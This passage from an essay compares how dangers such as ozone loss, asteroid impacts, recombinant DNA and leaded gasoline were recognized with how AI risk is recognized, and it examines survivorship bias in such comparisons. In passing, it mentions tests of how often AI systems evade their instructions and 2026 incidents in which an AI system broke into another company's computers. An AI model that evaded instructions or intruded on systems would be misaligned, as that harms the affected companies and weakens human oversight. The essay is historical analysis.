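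Only the first warning depended on Pollack's telephone call. The people who voted in 1973 were reacting to Boyer's talk, and tumor virus researchers had already met that January to discuss laboratory hazards. If Pollack had not called, I think somebody else would have raised the same worry within a year or two.

The form of the response was less inevitable. The organizers of the Asilomar meeting limited it to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They also wanted scientists to write the rules before politicians did. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that a different response was possible when it suspended some of the research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of ordinary residents to review it.

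Later tests reduced the alarm. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Officials then relaxed the guidelines in stages.

### How similar is AI risk?

The three cases differ from AI risk, and from each other, in ways that could affect how quickly people recognize a danger.

| Danger | Can people measure it beforehand? | Who gave the first effective warning? | Was there a visible event short of catastrophe? |
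|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes, from ozone readings and gas concentrations | Chemists new to the subject, with no stake in CFCs | Yes, the hole over Antarctica |
| Asteroid impact | Yes, from craters and orbits | A physicist, a geologist and two chemists | Yes, on Jupiter |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly, from tests on animals | The biologists doing the experiments | No |
| AI risk | Partly, from tests of what systems can do and how they misbehave | Mostly outsiders, joined later by leading AI researchers | Yes, if the incidents of 2026 count |

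The greatest advantage of the scientists who studied ozone and asteroids was that they could take measurements. The ozone readings at Halley would have kept falling whether or not anyone accepted Farman's explanation. But someone still had to analyze the readings in the right way. In 1986 Rowland and Neil Harris examined 56 years of ozone readings from Arosa, Switzerland, month by month. They found winter losses after 1970, although earlier statistical studies of the northern hemisphere had appeared to show no significant loss.

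AI risk has no standard measure comparable to the Dobson unit for ozone. Researchers can measure how often a system evades its instructions in a test, but they disagree about what the result implies for a much more capable system. The AI Impacts surveys measure opinions about the danger, which are a poor substitute for a measure of the danger itself. In this respect AI risk most resembles the risk from recombinant DNA in 1974, when experts could describe a plausible way for harm to happen but had no estimate of its probability.

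Recognition also came fastest for recombinant DNA. It took three years from the first public letter to official guidelines, compared with thirteen from the ozone theory to the Montreal Protocol and eighteen from the iridium paper to NASA's search goal. One likely reason is that the people who gave the warning could stop the dangerous work themselves. They also belonged to a small profession that depended heavily on public grants, and the pause delayed their research by only some months. Farman, by contrast, faced a company with products to sell.

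The early advocates of work on AI risk had no experiments of their own to stop. Horvitz brought AI researchers to Asilomar in 2009 because of the earlier recombinant DNA meeting there, but most of them had not come to report a danger they had found in their own work. By 2023 insiders, including company heads, were also giving warnings, but a pause would have cost their companies a lot of money. The recombinant DNA case therefore supports the idea that researchers can recognize a danger without an accident, but it gives little reason to expect an industry to do the same.

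The ozone hole and the marks on Jupiter were easier to interpret than the AI incidents. Shanklin told UKRI that the ozone hole was "absolutely clear cut" because you could show politicians a picture of it, and its link with skin cancer made it a matter of public health. Anyone could see from the marks on Jupiter what a similar object would do to the Earth. When an AI system breaks into another company's computers, the incident might be an early form of losing control or just the result of bad security.

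All three histories suggest that the first person to describe a danger is often replaceable. Stolarski, Crutzen, Smit and the voters of 1973 were all close to the same ideas. This supports inevitability, but less than it seems to, because they all worked in established sciences with paid researchers, laboratories and journals, while nobody was employed to study AI risk in 2000. Urey's paper may be a better comparison for that period, because it was neglected, and the Alvarez team published their results only seven years later, after finding the iridium while looking for something else.

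### The dangers missing from the list

This comparison makes recognition look more likely than it is, because it includes only dangers that people recognized, such as ozone depletion, asteroid impacts and recombinant DNA. A danger that nobody recognized has left no treaty or famous paper, so it cannot be included.

Three examples chosen because they are well documented can show that something is possible, such as recognition without an accident, but not how often it happens. Suppose a historian finds that twelve recognized dangers each had a determined early advocate. If no other dangers had such advocates, then every advocate succeeded. If another 108 advocates gave similar warnings that everyone forgot, then only 10% succeeded. The historian's list would be the same in both cases, because it includes only recognized dangers.

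Searching for forgotten warnings would help, but it is difficult. Many were wrong, and it isn't clear that the wrong ones should be counted. Studying dangers that people recognized very late is more practical, because these left records.

In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive for leaded gasoline, and newspapers reported that others had become violently delirious. In 1925, Alice Hamilton of Harvard and other experts on industrial disease warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Doctors could already detect lead in the body. A government committee found no good reason to ban the additive, and for decades the companies that sold it paid for most of the research on its safety. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded gasoline until the 1970s.
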